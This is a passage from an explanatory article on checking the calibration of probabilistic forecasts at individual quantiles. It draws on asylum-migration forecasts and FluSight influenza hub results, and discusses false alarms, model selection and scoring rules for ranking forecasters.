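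For forecasts one month ahead, the average share of outcomes below the stated quantile, counting ties as half, was 49.0% at the median, 90.4% at the 90th percentile, 94.8% at the 95th and 98.7% at the 99th. The table shows these results as exceedance rates and adds the lower tail and two longer horizons.

| Horizon | Below the 10th percentile (nominal 10%) | Above the median (50%) | Above the 90th (10%) | Above the 95th (5%) | Above the 99th (1%) |
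|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10.0% | 51.0% | 9.6% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Three months | 7.0% | 52.4% | 6.6% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Six months | 5.4% | 49.4% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

One month ahead, the forecasts were well calibrated on average. About 35 of 2,700 outcomes (1.3%) exceeded the 99th percentile, where 27 were expected. Chance could explain the difference, especially since a war or a border closure affects many countries at once. Six months ahead, calibration at the median was still almost exact, but only half as many outcomes as expected exceeded the 90th percentile. A country that prepared for that percentile would have kept more places ready than its accepted risk required. Zens and Bijak suggest that the uncertainty in their models grows too quickly with the horizon.

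The one-month results for individual countries show how easily a long table produces false alarms. In Austria and Poland, three outcomes exceeded the 99th percentile instead of the expected one. A calibrated forecaster would have three or more in about 8% of records of this length, so chance alone would produce about two such countries out of 27. Denmark's result is more unusual, with three outcomes above the 90th percentile instead of the expected ten. If countries' outcomes were independent, at least one of 27 calibrated countries would have a result that unusual about 19% of the time.

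Zens and Bijak compared 57 models and reported calibration for the one with the best CRPS in each country, using the same outcomes to select the model and to measure its calibration. This can make the selected model's calibration look better than it would be on new data. They could have avoided this by selecting models on the first 50 forecasts and reporting calibration on the last 50, though this would have left fewer forecasts to assess.

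### What epidemic forecast hubs report

Forecast hubs such as FluSight collect forecasts at 23 quantiles, but evaluations typically report only the coverage of the 50% and 95% intervals and the weighted interval score (WIS), which uses those quantiles to approximate the CRPS. Frutos and colleagues report national coverage for the CDC's combined flu forecast in 2022–23, and the table adds state results and two later seasons.

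| Season | National, 50% interval | National, 95% interval | States, 50% interval | States, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57.7% | 80.8% | 46.3% | 81.2% |
| 2023–24 | 44.2% | 90.7% | 50.7% | 92.1% |
| 2024–25 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 61.3% | 91.4% |

The 95% intervals covered too few outcomes every time, even when the 50% intervals covered too many, so it is worth reporting coverage for both. But coverage figures combine misses above the interval with misses below it, so the share of outcomes above the 97.5th percentile in the states in 2023–24 could have been anywhere from 0 to 7.9%.

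The hubs could easily publish the exact share, since they already hold the quantiles. According to R-universe, one scoring package for hub forecasts includes interval coverage and separate penalties for forecasting too high and too low. These penalties show the direction of the errors but not how often they occur at a given level. An older function for scoring hub forecasts, *score_forecasts*, also offered coverage for single quantiles.

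Some epidemic forecasters already report coverage at many levels. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* gives the coverage of 11 central intervals, from 10% to 99%, for COVID-19 forecasts in US states. Intervals up to 70% covered slightly too many outcomes, and those from 80% upwards covered too few. A forecaster who checked only the intervals up to 70% would have concluded that the forecasts should be narrower.

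Splitting results by conditions also matters. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the combined forecast's 95% intervals covered only 29% of state-level outcomes one week ahead and 15% four weeks ahead in the worst week of 2022–23 at each horizon. These minimums exaggerate the problem because the weeks were selected by outcome and all the states were in the same fast-growing epidemic. They still point to a real weakness during rapid change, and CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) warns that accuracy had again declined at such times. A fairer measure would group forecasts by how fast admissions had been rising when the teams submitted them.

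### Objections

Testing many levels raises the chance of a false alarm. A correction such as Bonferroni's lowers that chance but makes real failures harder to detect, as the 95th percentile in the worked example shows. Evaluators can avoid much of this loss of power by running a joint test first and then using the separate levels to locate the error. Reporting intervals also helps, because readers can see that a ratio of 1.2 at the 90th percentile might be anything from 0.9 to 1.6 and don't have to treat it as a pass or a failure. Testing only the median would also keep false alarms rare, but it would miss most of the failures that matter to planners.

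Reliable forecasts at the 99th percentile are possible for some quantities, so scoring forecasters at that level isn't pointless. The asylum models came close to the nominal rate there one month ahead. Forecasters do struggle even at less extreme levels. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, the volunteers' 90% intervals for case numbers contained only 62 to 69% of outcomes, and the combined forecast from the European hub's models did no better, with 69%.

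If the form omitted the 99th percentile, a planner who must prepare for a one-in-100 event would have to extrapolate from lower quantiles, and nobody would check the result. It is better to collect the percentile, publish the count and state how little a short record can prove. Pooling seasons would lengthen the record, but Frutos and colleagues note that the submitted models changed from year to year, so a pooled count may describe a mixture of models that no longer exist. For a single season, leaving the 99th percentile out of the ranking is reasonable, since one or two outcomes could decide it.

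A competition needs a single number to rank forecasts, but that number can hide a serious failure. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a model that took part in FluSight for several seasons. In 2023–24 it ranked 24th of 27 on the WIS, and its 90% intervals covered 71.7% of outcomes. The following season its forecasts were sharper, which the WIS rewards, and it was among the top models even though coverage had fallen to 52.6%.

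In the asylum forecasts, the best model also depended on the quantile level. In 20 of the 27 countries, the model with the lowest CRPS one month ahead did not have the lowest pinball loss at the 95th percentile. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because many of the 57 models were similar. Still, compared with a simple benchmark, the best models reduced the CRPS by about 10% on average and the loss at the 95th percentile by about 25%, so a ranking by CRPS would understate the potential benefit to planners.

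If the ranking serves one kind of user, that user's costs determine the level to score:

τ = cost of being one unit short / (cost of being one unit short + cost of one unit too many)

If a missing bed costs 19 times as much as an empty one, the right quantile level is 0.95, and pinball loss at that level ranks forecasters by the cost of acting on their forecasts. Organizers of a competition for many kinds of users can keep the CRPS or the WIS as the main score and report the exceedance ratios at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles next to each forecaster's rank.
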